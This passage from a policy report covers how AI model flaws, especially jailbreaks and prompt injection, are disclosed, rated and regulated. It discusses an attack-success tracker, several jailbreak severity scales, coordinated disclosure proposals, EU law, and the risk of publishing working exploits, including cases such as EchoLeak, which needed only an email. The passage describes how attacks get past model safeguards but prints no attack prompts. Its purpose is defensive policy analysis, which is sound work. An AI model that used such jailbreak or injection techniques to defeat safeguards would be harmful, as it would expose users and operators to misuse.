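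How far responsibility shifts depends on who controls the system. Someone who uses Claude through Anthropic's website cannot retrain it or adjust its classifiers, so those repairs remain Anthropic's job. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers takes on much more of the responsibility, so it needs to know how well the model resists attack before choosing it. Independent tests now provide some of that information. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan's public tracker, in which the attacker had up to 15 tries at prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 2.3 percent of the time, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3 percent. Gray Swan (2026) says that it funds these public tests itself, although it also does private evaluations for AI companies and developed 12 of the tracker's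 17 benchmarks with Nvidia.

Musser and colleagues summarise a 2022 workshop that Georgetown's CSET and Stanford held with experts from industry, universities and government. Most participants favoured extending existing security procedures to AI rather than inventing new ones. They wanted organisations to share information about attacks and to decide in advance when to take a flawed model offline and when to leave it running with mitigations. They also thought US agencies should clarify how their rules apply to AI security, but saw no need yet to change the laws against hacking.

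Sharing information about a flaw is difficult without a common way to refer to it. In a 2020 paper, Spring and colleagues conducted a thought experiment in which flaws in learning algorithms and trained models received CVE identifiers, the catalogue numbers security teams use to track ordinary vulnerabilities. They followed such a flaw from discovery through disclosure to response. An identifier could help academics who study these flaws communicate with the people who run the affected systems, though it would not make the flaws easier to fix.

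Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, which Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed in 2024, also covers harmful behaviour that is not a security vulnerability, such as bias. Developers would publish a fuller account of what a model is meant to do, so that a finder could show where the model falls short. An independent panel would settle disputes over whether a report describes a real flaw. The proposal addresses the sunglasses problem directly, but the panel could judge a model only against intentions its developer had written down.

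Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. Reporting is harder when a jailbreak works on several companies' models, because each company has to hear about it before it becomes public. Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced an agreement in March 2025 to share information about such threats, but the agreement does not by itself give outside researchers a way to report them.

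### Rating a jailbreak

Security teams rank ordinary flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and often use the score to decide what to fix first. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious Amazon's discovery was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

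1. Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
2. Breadth: how many kinds of target or attack does it work on?
3. Ease of weaponisation: how much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
4. Discoverability: how easily can an attacker get hold of it?

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Assessors may not lower the level, but they may raise it, for example because the jailbreak exposed one exceptionally dangerous flaw or because the developer has no quick way to mitigate the jailbreak.

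Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew about it would have scored high. Today the same jailbreak would score CJS-0, because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

Anthropic's own tests of the Fable 5 jailbreak would put its capability gain at or near zero, but they did not include the harder code, which could have helped resolve the government's concern. The scale would have given Anthropic and the government common terms, but they would still have had to agree on what to test. Who does the scoring would also matter, because a developer has an interest in a low score.

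A technique that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps secret, scores zero on discoverability, while a public one gets the maximum score. The severity level can therefore rise when the finder publishes, even though the model hasn't changed. A developer that ranked its repairs by this score might give a secret jailbreak low priority until its disclosure deadline was close. Project Zero avoids this problem for ordinary bugs by not using severity to set its disclosure deadlines.

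Other scales measure different things. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score out of 10:

score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects + 0.3 × quality of the answers)

A jailbreak that works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with answers of 80 percent quality, scores 6.95. The formula does not measure whether the answers give an attacker anything new, so a jailbreak that works everywhere but reveals only textbook facts could score highly and still be rated CJS-0. CNAS proposes that the government consider how widely a jailbreak works, whether it lasts through long tasks, how dangerous the results are and how many people can reproduce it. Its suggested responses range from patching the jailbreak to cutting off public access.

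The Frontier Model Forum released its own draft, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, in November 2026. The Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, according to Kumari in *Explained*. The framework scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria, which cover the capability gained, its scope and how easily an attacker can use it. Ferreira (2026) likens the framework to CVSS in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December.

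Neither Anthropic's explanation of its scale nor the CNAS proposal sets a response time for any level. This is a significant gap if the purpose is to avoid another dispute like the one in June. Two companies could agree that a jailbreak is critical and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model that afternoon or spend three weeks training a classifier. A useful deadline would also have to specify the action required, such as restricting the affected feature within a day and installing a tested filter within a month.

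### What EU law requires

The Cyber Resilience Act, one of two European laws that deal with these flaws, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after "a corrective or mitigating measure is available". It must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves, much as Lohn and Hoffman recommended.

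The Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to deal with vulnerabilities "without delay", in relation to the risks they pose, and have a policy for coordinated disclosure. Products must also come to market without known exploitable vulnerabilities, which looks difficult for anything built on a language model. However, this requirement applies only where relevant, based on the manufacturer's risk assessment. It is not yet clear how regulators will treat a weakness that all language models share. A chatbot offered purely as an online service generally falls outside the Act.

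The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use poisoned data or adversarial examples. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including adversarial testing and reporting serious incidents, have applied since August 2025.

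Neither law expressly requires a complete fix for every flaw in a model. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules allow a mitigating measure, and the AI Act requires an appropriate level of robustness. A developer with only a partial fix can therefore comply, but will probably have to show why the remaining risk is acceptable. That requires evidence such as attack success rates and false-positive rates, which many of the fix announcements described above omitted.

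### Whether published exploits are dangerous

Lohn and Hoffman also recommended that disclosures include working attacks more often. A security team can't tell from a version number whether its own fine-tuned model is vulnerable, so it needs an attack to test with. They thought this would be less risky than publishing attacks on ordinary software, because attacks on models were brittle and had little practical use.

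That described much of the evidence in 2022 reasonably well. A year later, Musser and colleagues wrote that most attacks had taken place in research settings, though there was some evidence of real hackers exploiting such flaws. The 2019 attack on Cylance was already an exception.

Language models have made the exceptions much more common. A universal jailbreak is often text that anyone can paste into a chat window, and EchoLeak needed only an email. In FAR.AI's tests, jailbreaks that an expert assembled were far more likely than random ones to work across three or more types of threat. These examples show that attacks can be reliable and easy to carry out, but they don't show how often criminals use them.

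Publishing a working jailbreak is therefore riskier than Lohn and Hoffman expected, especially because the developer may have blocked only that exact wording. Their point about testing still holds, though, because the operator of a fine-tuned model has few other ways to find out whether it is vulnerable. A finder can give the full attack to the affected developers and trusted testers, and publish only the type of attack and the available mitigations. Publishing the whole attack still carries little risk if it is a sticker that fools one camera in good light.
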